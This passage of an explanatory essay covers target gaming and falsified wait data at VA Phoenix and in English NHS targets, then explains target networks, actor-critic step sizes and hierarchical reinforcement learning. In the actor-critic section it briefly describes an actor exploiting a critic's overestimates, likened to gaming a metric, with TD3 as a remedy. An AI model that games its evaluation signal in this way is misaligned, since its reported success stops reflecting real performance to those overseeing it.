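VHA's 2014 national audit concluded that the 14-day target was unattainable because there were too few appointments for the growing number of patients. Like the reactor with its steam valve fully open, the clinics were already at their limit, so a stricter target could not make them see more patients. Schedulers couldn't hire doctors to meet the target, but they could change the dates in the records used to judge them.

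Headquarters saw the waits that the schedulers recorded. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in the English health service, explain why such a view is not enough. When an organisation reports that it has met its targets, a central controller cannot tell whether

- all is well,
- the organisation has neglected work that nobody measures,
- it has met the target in a way that defeats the purpose, or
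- it has missed the target and manipulated the data.

More frequent reviews would not have helped headquarters tell these apart, because with monthly reviews it would have received the same false figures eleven months sooner.

Headquarters had other information that it failed to act on and that did not affect the yearly scores. The Inspector General had published 18 reports on scheduling problems since 2005, and in 2008 had found staff at Phoenix itself altering appointments to hide long waits. An April 2010 VHA memorandum described many of the tricks that investigators found four years later.

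In May 2013 VHA waived the rule that hospital directors must certify their compliance with the scheduling policy. Some directors had been afraid to sign for figures that the Inspector General might later find wrong. VHA asked them to complete a checklist about their own hospitals instead. Phoenix and 114 of the other 127 facilities reported that they identified and avoided improper scheduling. A year later, VHA's national audit interviewed schedulers and found that at 76% of facilities at least one had been told to enter a date other than the one the patient wanted. One scheduler was enough to count a facility, and the audit covered more sites than the checklist, but the contrast suggests that the self-assessments were worth little.

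### Targets in the English health service

From 2001 to 2005, the English health service published annual ratings of zero to three stars for each hospital trust, based mostly on whether it met a few key targets. Chief executives of trusts with no stars risked losing their jobs. Wales and Scotland also had targets but did not rank their hospitals, so they can be compared with England.

Comparisons with the rest of the United Kingdom favour England. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) examined a target shared by all four UK countries, which was for ambulances to reach 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes. England was the only country to meet the target and the only one to tie it to star ratings. Hospital waits had fallen in England by 2002 and risen in Wales, according to LSE, the university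 where Bevan works. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper and colleagues, 2010) used differences between the countries to isolate the effect of the waiting-time targets, and found that the targets shortened waits without any apparent harm to other care.

Public embarrassment seems to have been a large part of what motivated managers. Bevan and Hamblin describe a Wisconsin experiment with reports on the quality of 24 hospitals. Hospitals whose results were published made significantly greater efforts to improve than hospitals that received their results privately or not at all. Patients did not switch hospitals in response, so the managers were protecting their hospitals' reputations rather than income. A manager who fears for the hospital's reputation also has a reason to manipulate the figures.

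Some English ambulance services altered the response times they were judged by. Bevan and Hood found recorded times bunched just under the eight-minute limit. For example, if 8% of ambulances really arrive during the eighth minute and 7% during the ninth, rewriting half of the ninth-minute arrivals as 7 minutes 59 seconds changes those figures to 11.5% and 3.5%. A spike just below the limit with a dip just above it is a typical sign of tampering when staff cannot control the real timing that precisely, and ambulance drivers cannot aim to arrive within a few seconds of the limit.

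A hospital, however, can choose to book a patient for day 13, so a spike in recorded waits just below a 14-day limit may be accurate. Bevan and Hood call this crowding towards the target. It shortens long waits but lengthens some short ones. To distinguish it from tampering, an auditor needs a second measurement of the same events, such as vehicle tracking or the date on an enrolment form. If the two differ, someone has altered the record or counted the wait from the wrong time. At Phoenix, the warning sign was a spike at zero, with 66% of established patients' primary care appointments recorded as having no wait.

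Gaming shows up in what the target leaves out. In 2005 a voter told Tony Blair that, because of a target that family doctors should see patients within 48 hours, local health services were refusing to book appointments any further ahead, much as the Phoenix clerks left later slots empty. *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, an article in Public Finance, reports that non-urgent callers, for whom there was no target, sometimes waited several hours. New York's published death rates after heart surgery fell quickly, but according to one study that Bevan and Hamblin cite, such reports give surgeons a reason to turn away difficult cases.

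Honest figures can also influence the target. Soviet planners often based next year's quota on this year's output, so a factory manager who expected to stay had a reason to exceed the plan only slightly. A single fixed target for everyone removes this incentive, but Bevan and Hood point out that it increases the crowding.

Bevan (2009) defended the targets in a *British Medical Journal* debate, *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, arguing that they had brought real improvements in care. His opponent, James Gubb, argued that they distracted from underlying problems that mattered to patients. Some of the ambulance gains must be smaller than they look, since the services produced their own figures. But the other three countries missed the target so badly that they would have counted as failing under the English system, and altering recorded times near the limit seems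 unlikely to explain all of the gap.

### Remedies and later audits

After the interim report, the acting VA Secretary removed the 14-day goal from performance contracts. This reduced the motive to falsify waits, although schedulers could still enter whatever dates they liked. The change created no new appointments, and if the English evidence applies to the VA, it also removed some of the pressure that shortens real waits.

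Independent checks instead reduce the opportunity to falsify records. The VA Office of Inspector General recommended routine checks of randomly chosen appointments, and an internal group with direct access to the head of VHA to validate national figures. A small sample can be enough to detect a problem. If a tenth of a clinic's entries are false, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. However, the auditor needs evidence that comes from someone other than the schedulers, and staff at Phoenix had routinely destroyed the printouts after use. Reconstructing events afterwards takes a lot of work. The VA Office of Inspector General (2017) lists 292 interviews and about 1,035,000 emails and other files for a later investigation of the Phoenix allegations.

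Another remedy is to have the software record who changed what, and when. The VA's scheduling software could do this, but parts of this function were switched off, so investigators could not tell whether anyone had maliciously altered the data. At their request, the VA switched it on nationwide. Staff had reported that dead patients were reappearing on the waiting list, and some suspected colleagues of hiding deaths. With the function on, investigators soon found that in the seven cases they could check, an automatic routine had reversed the entry because nobody had yet recorded a date of death in the patient's file.

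An automatic timestamp cannot register a request that nobody enters, so it has to begin with the patient's first contact, such as an enrolment form or a phone call, and the measuring rule has to use that date. In England, the ambulance review changed the measuring rule. It shortened the limit for the most urgent calls from eight minutes to seven and stopped the clock only when the right kind of vehicle arrived, which makes it harder to score well by sending whichever vehicle is nearest.

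Later audits found that problems persisted. New allegations from July 2015 led to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Consult Management Issues*. The review found that Phoenix staff had wrongly cancelled referrals to specialists during 2015, partly because they were unsure of the procedures, according to the blog post *Phoenix VA Caught In Appointment Cancelation Scheme, Again*. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, followed 180 newly enrolled veterans at six VA medical centres. Sixty had not seen a primary care doctor, and VHA's measure of waiting times still left out the time before a scheduler made contact. In 2022 the Inspector General criticised VHA for calculating waits inconsistently and not explaining its methods clearly to the public. The Accountability Office added VA health care to its list of high-risk federal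 programmes in 2015 and still had it there in 2025, though for problems that go well beyond waiting times.

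## Target networks and actor-critic learning: two step sizes in one training run

The schedulers at Phoenix entered the dates from which headquarters calculated their results, although nobody had meant to give them control over the figures. In much of *reinforcement learning*, engineers deliberately let a learner supply part of its own target. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program observes a state, such as the picture on a video game screen, takes an action and receives a reward, such as points. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward.

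### Learning from one's own estimates

Many programs learn *values* because rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them. The value Q(s, a) is the total reward the program can expect if it takes action a in state s and then continues as well as possible. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten more steps adds about 0.35 to the value.

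The program could estimate a value by playing to the end and adding up the rewards, but this takes a long time and the totals vary a lot from one game to the next. *Bootstrapping* replaces the rest of the game with the program's current estimate of it. After a single step, the program has the target

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions available there. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, then moves the old estimate part of the way to the target:

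Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (y − Q(s, a))

The fraction α is the *step size*. Most of the target y can come from the program's own estimates. If a game gives one point per step forever and γ is 0.99, every state is worth 100 points, and the target consists of 1 point of actual reward and 99 points of estimate.

When Q is a table with a separate entry for each state and action, an update changes only one entry. In a neural network, the same parameters affect all the estimates. Two successive screens of a game look almost the same, so an update that raises the estimate for one usually raises it for the next. This also raises the target that the first estimate is being moved towards.

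### A frozen copy of the network

In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. Their program, DQN (short for deep Q-network), learned to play 49 Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. To keep the targets steady, they calculated them with a second network, the *target network*. If θ stands for the parameters of the network in training and θ⁻ for those of the target network, the target is

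y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

DQN holds the target parameters θ⁻ fixed for 10,000 updates, overwrites them with the current θ, and repeats. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a compromise between changing the target at every step, which can make learning unstable, and never changing it, which prevents progress.

Here the fast loop trains θ towards fixed targets, and the slow loop refreshes the copy. The slow loop copies whatever values the fast loop has reached, right or wrong. It has no measurement of its own, unlike the reactor's product controller, which had a thermometer. The network therefore produces all of its next target except the game's score, and it cannot change that score or the refresh interval.

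Mnih and colleagues tested the target network by switching it off in five games. They did the same with the *replay memory*, a store of past steps from which DQN draws random samples for training. The table gives the best average scores, rounded, after 10 million training frames.

| Game | Full DQN | No target network | No replay memory | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 317 | 241 | 10 | 3 |
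| Enduro | 1,006 | 831 | 142 | 29 |
| River Raid | 7,447 | 4,103 | 2,868 | 1,453 |
| Seaquest | 2,894 | 823 | 1,003 | 276 |
| Space Invaders | 1,089 | 826 | 373 | 302 |

Removing the target network lowered scores by 17% to 72% across the five games. Removing the replay memory lowered them more in four of the five. DQN still learned to play without a target network, so the network improved learning in these games but was not essential. The test was short compared with the main experiments, which used 50 million frames.

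Many later programs refresh the copy slightly at every update:

θ⁻ ← (1 − τ) θ⁻ + τ θ

With τ = 0.001, the target network has a time constant of about 1,000 updates. The *soft update* makes it an ordinary slow variable that changes without sudden jumps.

### Two states and one parameter

A standard example with two states shows what freezing can and cannot do (the arithmetic is the author's own). A program always moves from the first state to the second and never receives a reward, so both states are worth zero. It estimates their values as w and 2w, which are correct only if w = 0. The program updates only the first state's estimate, with a discount of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1.

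The target for the first state is 0.9 × 2w, or 1.8w, and each update adds 0.1 × (1.8w − w) to w. So each update multiplies w by 1.08, and the target stays 80% above the estimate however large w gets.

If the program computes the target from a frozen copy w⁻, the target stays at 1.8w⁻ between refreshes, and w settles there. At the refresh, w⁻ takes this new value and the next target is again 1.8 times higher, so freezing slows the growth but doesn't stop it. Over 100 updates, w grows about 2,200-fold without a frozen copy, 66-fold if the program refreshes the copy every ten updates, and 1.8-fold if it refreshes once at the end.

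The fast loop in this example has a time constant of about 9.5 updates, so a refresh interval of 100 updates gives a timescale ratio of more than 10, which is ample by Skogestad's rule for process plants. But the reduced slow model is w⁻ → 1.8w⁻, which multiplies w⁻ by 1.8 at each refresh, so widening the gap in speed cannot make the estimates converge.

The trouble arises because the data omits what happens after the second state, where the game ends and the target is zero. If the program also trained on that step and fitted both states equally to a frozen copy, w would settle at 0.36w⁻, and each refresh would remove 64% of the error. *Off-policy* learning means learning about one policy from data that another policy produced. Q-learning is usually off-policy because it learns from old steps and random experiments. Researchers call the combination of off-policy data, bootstrapping and shared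 parameters the "deadly triad", and it can make the estimates diverge.

Different estimates for the same two states give different results. The next table shows the factor by which w is multiplied from one refresh to the next, again with updates only on the first state. Each update changes w by the step size times the error times the slope of the estimate, which is 1 for an estimate of w and 4 for an estimate of 4w. If the factor is between −1 and 1, w shrinks towards its correct value, zero.

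| Estimates of the two states | Refresh after every update | After 5 updates | After 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| w and 2w | 1.08 | 1.33 | 1.80 |
| w and −2w | 0.72 | −0.15 | −1.80 |
| 4w and −4w | −2.04 | −1.05 | −0.90 |

When the value estimates are w and −2w, ordinary Q-learning converges, but freezing the target for a long time makes it diverge. The frozen target has the opposite sign to w and a larger magnitude, and a long freeze allows enough updates for w to reach it. If the target is frozen for 12 or more updates at a time, w grows in magnitude.

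The opposite happens with 4w and −4w. A single update overshoots because the estimate and its target move in opposite directions, and freezing the target reduces the overshoot. In this example, w shrinks for intervals of 2, 4, and 6 or more, but grows for 1, 3 and 5.

*Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) proves a general version for estimates that are linear in their parameters. The condition concerns the map from one frozen copy to the next when each frozen problem is solved completely. If this map is stable, every sufficiently long refresh interval works, and so does every sufficiently small τ in the soft version, provided the step size is small enough for the frozen problem. The best action can change during training, so the map can switch from one refresh to the next, and stability requires errors to shrink under every possible sequence of switches. This condition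 is sufficient but not necessary, and the main proof leaves out sampling noise.

The third row of the table resembles a more general explanation of why target networks often help. *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) concludes that target networks can compensate for poor conditioning, where the same change has a much stronger effect in some parameters than in others. A step size that suits the weak directions then overshoots in the strong ones. The paper proves that, under some regularity conditions, a well-tuned refresh interval can guarantee convergence even for neural networks and off-policy data.

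### How often to refresh

Freezing the target network delays useful information as well as errors. In a corridor of ten moves with a reward at the end, if all estimates start at zero, only the last move has a target above zero during the first interval. Each refresh extends this to one earlier move, so with DQN's interval of 10,000 updates, the estimate for the first move stays at zero for 90,000 updates.

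Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, treat the refresh as an outer loop around an inner one and calculate the best interval. They work with tables, where the slow map is always stable. If Eₙ is the largest error at refresh n and ηₙ the average error left over from the inner loop, then on average

Eₙ₊₁ ≤ γ Eₙ + ηₙ

With γ = 0.9 and a constant inner error of 0.1, this bound falls towards 1 but never below it. While the estimates are off by 50, an inner error of 0.1 hardly matters, and a short interval saves time. Later the inner error limits the accuracy, and the inner loop needs longer to average out the noise. Weissmann and colleagues prove that the interval should grow in proportion to γ^(−2n/3), where n is the number of refreshes. For γ = 0.9 this is about 7% per refresh, so the interval doubles roughly every ten refreshes.

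In theory, gradually lengthening the interval between target-network updates improves on the best constant interval by only a logarithmic factor, but its practical benefit may be more stable training. In a grid world and a simulated lunar landing, training with short constant intervals sometimes failed completely. With medium intervals it progressed quickly and then stalled, and with long ones it was slow but succeeded. Growing intervals made training noticeably steadier. The landing experiments used plain gradient descent instead of the usual optimiser, Adam, to stay close to the theory.

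Stale targets hurt learning in other experiments too. *Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning with Regularized Corrections* (2020) tested target networks refreshed every 4, 64 and 256 updates on several small problems, and found that they made Q-learning worse.

In *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), the current network calculates the targets instead of the frozen copy, and the estimates may not move too far from the frozen copy's in one go. Returning to targets from the frozen copy and removing this limit caused the largest drop in performance of any change tested on eight games, probably because information then reached the targets more slowly. The experiment made both changes at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

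### Q-learning without a target network

The frozen copy may be unnecessary if something else keeps the targets under control. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) uses LayerNorm, which shifts and rescales the signals in a network layer so that they have a mean of zero and a standard size for every input.

The two-state example suggests why this might work. The target grew faster than the estimate there because the second state's value depended twice as strongly on w. If both states' estimates are w, the target is 0.9w and each update multiplies w by 0.99, so the estimate shrinks to zero without a frozen copy.

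Gallici and colleagues prove something similar for a network with a LayerNorm layer. The normalisation limits how strongly the targets can respond to the final layer's weights, whichever policy produced the data. A small penalty on large weights cancels the instability this response still causes. Curvature in the network's response also causes instability, but this fades as the layer becomes wider. The theorem guarantees that some finite width is enough but doesn't give that width. It also guarantees only that the estimates settle, possibly at wrong values. A large penalty makes this worse by pulling them all towards zero.

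The method's estimates converged on Baird's counterexample, a small problem designed to make ordinary off-policy learning diverge. This was mostly because of LayerNorm. The full algorithm, PQN, reached human-level scores in 40 of 57 Atari games. It matched the median score of Rainbow, a much more complex descendant of DQN, in about a fiftieth of the training time.

These results show that Q-learning can perform well without a target network, but they don't measure the effect of removing it. PQN runs many copies of a game in parallel on a graphics processor, which accounts for much of the speed. It also replaces the large replay memory with recent steps. Adding a large memory back made training take six times longer and didn't change the final score. In a test on ten games, targets that combined rewards from several steps did much better than targets with one step of reward. The multi-step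 targets contain more actual reward and less of the network's own estimates, which makes a frozen copy less important.

*CrossQ* (2019) also drops target networks, but it uses a different normalisation, computed across a batch of training examples. Gallici and colleagues found that adding CrossQ's techniques to PQN made it perform worse on Atari. The best normalisation seems to depend on the rest of the program.

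### Step sizes that shrink at different rates

A program can also separate two speeds by updating both variables at every step with different step sizes. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro showed in 1951 how a single variable can converge when every measurement is noisy. The step sizes αₙ must satisfy

Σ αₙ = ∞ and Σ αₙ² < ∞

The first condition lets the variable travel as far as it needs to from any starting point. The second makes the steps shrink fast enough for the noise to average out. Step sizes of 1/n satisfy both conditions.

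In 1997 Vivek Borkar extended the method to two coupled variables. With x as the slow variable and z as the fast one, the updates are

z ← z + aₙ (g(x, z) + noise)

x ← x + bₙ (f(x, z) + noise)

Both sequences satisfy the conditions above, and bₙ/aₙ tends to zero. For example, aₙ could be 1/n^0.6 and bₙ could be 1/n. The ratio aₙ/bₙ is then n^0.4, which is about 16 after 1,000 updates and 100 after 100,000.

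Borkar's theorem needs conditions much like Tikhonov's. From any starting point, the fast variable z must settle at a single value h(x) for every frozen x, and the reduced model must settle at a single x*. The functions must be reasonably smooth, the noise must average to zero with limited variance, and both variables must stay bounded. Then x converges to x* and z to h(x*) with probability one. A fixed ratio leaves an error of order ε in Tikhonov's theorem, but here the ratio grows without limit, so the error disappears. However, the slow variable moves more and more slowly, and the theorem doesn't establish how long convergence takes.

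*Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) analyses a target network in similar terms, with the copy as the slow variable and the current parameters as the fast one. It proves convergence for linear estimates of a fixed policy's values. Parts of a network can also be trained at different speeds for reasons unrelated to targets. *Multirate Training of Neural Networks* (Vlaar and Leimkuhler, 2022) updates most of a network only every fifth step to save computing time.

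### Why the critic learns faster than the actor

The best-known use of two step sizes is *actor-critic* learning. The *actor* is the policy, which has its own parameters. The *critic* estimates the value of each action, assuming the program follows the current policy afterwards. Training makes an action more likely when its estimated value is higher than that of the alternatives.

An action's value depends on what the policy does afterwards. A short path along a cliff is a bad choice for a robot that stumbles but a good one for a robot that walks steadily. If the robot's walking improves but the critic's estimate still reflects earlier falls, the actor keeps avoiding the path. The critic's estimates therefore need to settle before the policy changes much, so the critic has to learn faster than the actor.

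Vijay Konda and Borkar gave the first analysis of this kind for actor-critic methods in 1999, according to *A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2026). Konda and John Tsitsiklis then treated policies with more general parameters. Their critic is linear in features matched to the actor's parameters, because the actor's update requires only the part of the value estimates that affects its gradient. They proved that the slope of the average reward, as a function of the actor's parameters, repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero, or only within some margin of zero for critics that rely more on bootstrapping. The slope can be zero even for a mediocre policy that no small change improves.

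In the reactor, the slow controller sets a target for the fast one to meet. In actor-critic learning, the slow actor's policy determines what the fast critic has to estimate, and the actor uses those estimates to improve its policy.

In a basic actor-critic program, the rewards affect the actor only through the critic, so errors in the critic, the fast loop, are more serious than fast-loop errors were in the reactor. They act like errors in the product thermometer rather than the jacket thermometer.

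Suppose action A is worth 2 and action B is worth 1.5, but the critic rates B at 2.5. The actor shifts towards B. If the program learns from its own current behaviour, it now tries B more often, the lower-than-predicted rewards reduce the critic's rating of B, and the actor shifts back. A faster critic limits how far the actor shifts before the rating is corrected. If the program learns from a fixed log in which B rarely occurs, the critic may never correct its rating, however fast it is.

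An actor trained to maximise the critic's rating is also likely to find actions that the critic overrates. This is closer to gaming than to tampering, because the actor exploits the estimates without editing them. In 2018 Scott Fujimoto, Herke van Hoof and David Meger proposed a widely used remedy called TD3. It trains two critics, uses the lower of their estimates in the targets, and updates the actor once for every two critic updates. Using the lower estimate counters overestimation, and updating the actor less often gives the critics more time to settle.

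### One timescale, and the reverse order

Actor-critic learning can converge without a speed gap that grows for ever. With no sensor lag, the pair of linear loops worked by hand at the start converges at any ratio, though it overshoots when the ratio is below 4. A similar result is much harder to prove for actor-critic learning because of noise, changing policies and curved cost functions. *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* (2026) credits Castro and Meir with the first such proof, in 2009, which showed convergence only to the neighbourhood of an optimal value. According to the paper, practitioners rarely use the two-timescale versions.

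Researchers compare such methods by how the number of samples needed grows as the permitted error, ε, shrinks. A 2022 analysis of a two-timescale method gave an upper bound that grows as ε^−2.5, and a 2023 analysis of a single-timescale method gave one that grows as ε^−2, both up to logarithmic factors. Reducing the error tenfold therefore multiplies the first bound by about 316 and the second by 100, ignoring those factors. Each bound depends on its proof's assumptions, so the comparison doesn't prove that two-timescale methods are slower in practice.

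Hamza and Chen (2026), in *Achieving ε⁻² Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions*, prove the rate of ε⁻² for finding a nearly optimal policy, where many earlier results only reached a point of zero slope. Their method updates actor and critic together at every step. They write V for the actor's error and W for the critic's, both suitably squared and averaged. Leaving out the noise terms, one step gives

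V ← at most (1 − κ₁ω) V + D₁ W

W ← at most (1 − κ₂α) W + D₂ V

where ω and α are the actor's and critic's step sizes, κ₁ and κ₂ are positive constants, and D₁ and D₂ measure how much each error feeds the other. If D₂ is less than κ₁ω and D₁ is less than κ₂α, adding the lines shows that V + W shrinks. With invented values of κ₁ω = 0.01, κ₂α = 0.1, D₁ = 0.05 and D₂ = 0.005, the total falls by at least 0.5% per step. Neither learner has to wait for the other to settle, as long as each corrects its own error faster than it disturbs its partner.

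"Single-timescale" means that the ratio ω/α stays constant during training, though the two step sizes can differ. In Hamza and Chen's theorem, this ratio must stay below a threshold that depends on the problem, so the actor's steps must still be small enough relative to the critic's. Making the ratio smaller than necessary has a drawback, because halving it quadruples one of the noise terms in their bound.

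Hamza and Chen assume that some policy can get from every state to every other, which is a weak requirement. They also make the stronger assumption that the data come from a fixed policy that tries every action, so the actor can't change what the critic sees. Their proof covers tables, not neural networks. The bound is also far too large to predict training times. Even for the better of their two critics, it contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)¹⁴, which is 10²⁸ for a discount of 0.99. They say this dependence can probably be improved.

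The two speeds can also be reversed, as in the *critic-actor* method that Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin proposed in 2023, where the actor is fast and the critic slow. Ordinary actor-critic learning resembles policy iteration, which evaluates a policy thoroughly before improving it, whereas critic-actor learning resembles value iteration, which picks the best actions for the current values straight away and then revises the values a little. Policy iteration and value iteration both lead to an optimal policy when the calculations are exact.

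*Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025) reaches the same ε⁻² rate with this order and a very small gap between the step sizes. The ratio of the actor's step size to the critic's grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of updates. If the constants in the two step sizes are equal, the ratio is 2.6 after a thousand updates and 3.7 after a million, still below the minimum of 4 that Skogestad recommends for a pair of controllers.

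## Manager and worker networks: a slow policy that sets goals for a fast one

*Hierarchical reinforcement learning* uses two policies, whereas in actor-critic learning the actor and critic together improve one. A slow policy, the *manager*, chooses a goal, and a fast one, the *worker*, chooses actions to reach it. The manager's output is the worker's target, just as the output of the reactor's product controller is the jacket controller's target. But an engineer tunes the jacket controller before the product controller uses it, whereas the manager and worker usually start untrained and learn at the same time.

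### Reward hiding and information hiding

In the early 1990s, Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* described an early design of this kind, modelled on a feudal estate. Each manager has complete power over the level below, which it rewards or punishes, and answers to the manager above. Only the lowest level acts in the world.

*Reward hiding* means that a manager rewards its worker for carrying out an order, whether or not the order was a good one. Suppose a program is searching a maze and the manager orders a move north, although the exit lies to the south. The worker gets its full reward for going north and would get nothing for going south, even if it found the exit. This lets the lower levels learn to move around the maze before the program has ever found the exit.

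*Information hiding* means that each level receives only the information it needs. A maze of 32 by 32 squares has 1,024 positions, but the manager of the whole maze distinguishes only the maze's four quarters. The worker is not given its manager's own goal. Both restrictions reduce the number of situations that each level has to learn about.

In Dayan and Hinton's test, the maze was divided into quarters, each quarter was divided into smaller quarters, and so on, with a manager for each area. A manager could order a move in one of four directions or a search of the current area. The order stayed in force until the program entered a new area at that manager's level. Higher-level managers therefore gave orders less often, because the areas at each level were twice as wide as those at the level below. A manager revised its estimate of an order's cost only when the levels below had obeyed.

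The feudal program was slower than ordinary Q-learning at first, since it wasted many moves on impossible orders, but later it learned much faster. The pattern was similar when they moved the exit, because the program took a while to stop searching the old place but could already travel efficiently between areas. They had hardly tuned either program and advise caution in interpreting the results.

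They also list the design's drawbacks. Workers have to learn to obey every order, including useless ones. A more serious problem is that a manager's coarse view can make a task insoluble. If a wall divides a quarter of the maze, "go east" may work on one side and fail on the other, and a manager whose input identifies only the quarter has no information about which side the worker is on.

In *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Ahilan and Dayan (2019) later tested the approach with several workers acting at once. Workers rewarded for reaching their manager's goals did substantially better than agents that shared one common reward, and their performance held up better as the system grew. These results depended on giving the manager an adequate set of goals to choose from.

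A feudal worker cannot change its target or the rule used to judge it, but it determines what each order does in practice. An order starts as an arbitrary symbol and gains an effect only as the worker learns to respond to it. When the worker's response changes, so does the order's effect.

### HIRO, step by step

Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, designed an algorithm called HIRO that deals with this problem. They trained it on a simulated four-legged robot, known as the ant, which had to find its way through mazes and push blocks. Write s for the ant's position, including its joints, and g for the goal. The algorithm repeats this cycle:

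1. Every c steps, the manager looks at the ant's state and outputs a goal g, which is a desired change in s.
2. At every step, the worker looks at the state and the goal and chooses how hard to turn each joint.
3. The ant moves from s to s′, and the worker receives the reward −‖s + g − s′‖, the negative of the remaining distance to the goal.
4. A fixed formula replaces g with s + g − s′, so that the goal stays at the same place while the ant moves.
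5. After c steps, the manager receives the sum of the task's own rewards and chooses a new goal.

With c = 10 and simulated steps of a tenth of a second, the worker acts ten times a second and the manager once. If the goal is 3 units east and the ant moves half a unit east, the remaining goal is 2.5 units east and the worker's reward is −2.5. After another half-unit step east, the reward is −2.

The worker is rewarded for following the manager's goals, whether or not they help with the task. In one test, a movable block stands between a simulated ant and its target, and walking straight ahead pushes the block into the only way through. If the manager sets a goal straight ahead, a worker that moves towards it earns a good reward even though it blocks the passage. Only the manager's reward falls, so only the manager learns to set goals that lead around the block.

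Both networks learn from a replay memory of past steps, as DQN does, but the manager's records go out of date as the worker changes. Suppose an early worker pushes with a force equal to a tenth of the goal, and after more training with half of it. The memory contains a step where the goal was 5, the push was 0.5 and the movement was small. The current worker would push with a force of 2.5 for that goal, so the record no longer shows what a goal of 5 achieves. A goal of 1 would make the current worker push with a force of 0.5, as in the record. HIRO therefore changes the recorded goal from 5 to 1 before the manager learns from it.

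For real cases with ten steps and many joints, HIRO looks for the goal g̃ that minimises

Σ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ)‖²

where aᵢ are the recorded actions and μ is the current worker's policy. It tries ten candidates, namely the original goal, the movement that actually took place and eight random goals near that movement. This *relabelling* edits the record from which the manager learns, but it leaves the task's rewards alone, and neither network controls the edit.

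After 10 million training steps, HIRO's best policies succeeded in 99% of attempts at the maze, 92% at the block-pushing task and 66% at a task that required pushing a block into a chasm and crossing on it. A single policy made almost no progress. HIRO also did far better than an earlier design, FeUdal Networks, but Nachum and colleagues had to rebuild that design from its published description, so its near-zero scores are weaker evidence.

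Without relabelling, HIRO still did quite well on the easier tasks but clearly worse on the two with blocks. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) reports a similar benefit in a U-shaped ant maze, where relabelling made learning faster. HIRO's version also worked better there than one that takes whatever state the worker reached as the goal.

A simpler remedy is to follow Skogestad's advice for process plants and tune the fast loop first, then the slow one. Nachum and colleagues tried this by training the worker alone for 2 million steps, freezing it and then training the manager. This helped in a uniform task where the ant gathered apples. It hurt performance in the harder navigation tasks, because the ant needed new skills in parts of the maze it had not reached during the first stage.

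### Why a hierarchy helps

When a program can observe everything relevant to its task, a single policy that decides afresh at every step can be optimal, so in principle a manager adds nothing. Yet managers have succeeded in practice. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) used experiments on four ant tasks to separate four common explanations for this success.

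| Proposed benefit | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The manager learns from longer stretches, so news of a reward spreads back faster | Vary the length of the stretches used in training | Any length above one step was enough |
| Goals are easier to learn about than joint movements | Train a single policy partly on the hierarchy's experience | The single policy did about as well, with a slight drop in one task |
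| Keeping a goal for several steps makes the ant explore further | Vary how long each goal lasts | Longer goals tended to help in three of the four tasks |
| Random goals explore better than random joint movements | Let a single policy take turns with another that heads for random places | This matched the hierarchy in three of the four tasks |

A random walk shows why how long a goal lasts matters for exploration. A robot that picks a new random direction at each of 100 steps typically ends up about 10 steps from where it started. If it keeps each direction for ten steps, it typically ends up about 32 steps away.

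In the second experiment, the single policy drew 30% of its training data from the hierarchy and 70% from its own attempts. To do well, it needed targets that combine several steps of reward, which also helped PQN. Even with such targets, it made almost no progress when it trained only on its own attempts. The hierarchy therefore contributed good data, not a better way of learning from it.

In the last experiment, the program chose at random between the two policies every few steps, with a 20% chance of choosing the explorer. Another method with no manager switched at random between five policies, all optimised for the task's own reward, and also matched the hierarchy in three of the four tasks. From these results, Nachum and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of hierarchy to exploration.

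Their tasks all used the same simulated body and their hierarchies all used a fixed c, so other designs might benefit in other ways. They also didn't test whether a trained worker helps with new tasks, which is one of the main reasons to want one. *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also reports that hierarchies generally beat single-level programs in its experiments, but the effect seemed to weaken with more levels.

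HIRO's ratio of 10 matches Skogestad's preferred value, but for a different reason. In the reactor, the ratio gives the jacket time to settle. The ant's manager could learn from stretches much shorter than ten steps, and the ratio mattered more for keeping the ant moving in one direction.

### A slow and a fast module in one network

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, built the two speeds into a single network that solves puzzles. The network, called HRM, has a slow module H and a fast module L. L updates its internal state T times while H's state stays fixed. Then H updates once, using L's final state, and the cycle repeats. After N cycles, the network reads the answer from H.

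This is an unusual use of freezing the slow variable, a technique from singular perturbation theory. An ordinary recurrent network, which feeds its state back into itself, tends to settle, after which further steps change little. In HRM, each update of H changes the state at which L would come to rest, so L starts moving again. Wang and colleagues argue that this gives the network N × T useful steps of computation. Training adjusts both modules to make the final answer correct, with no reward for either one obeying the other.

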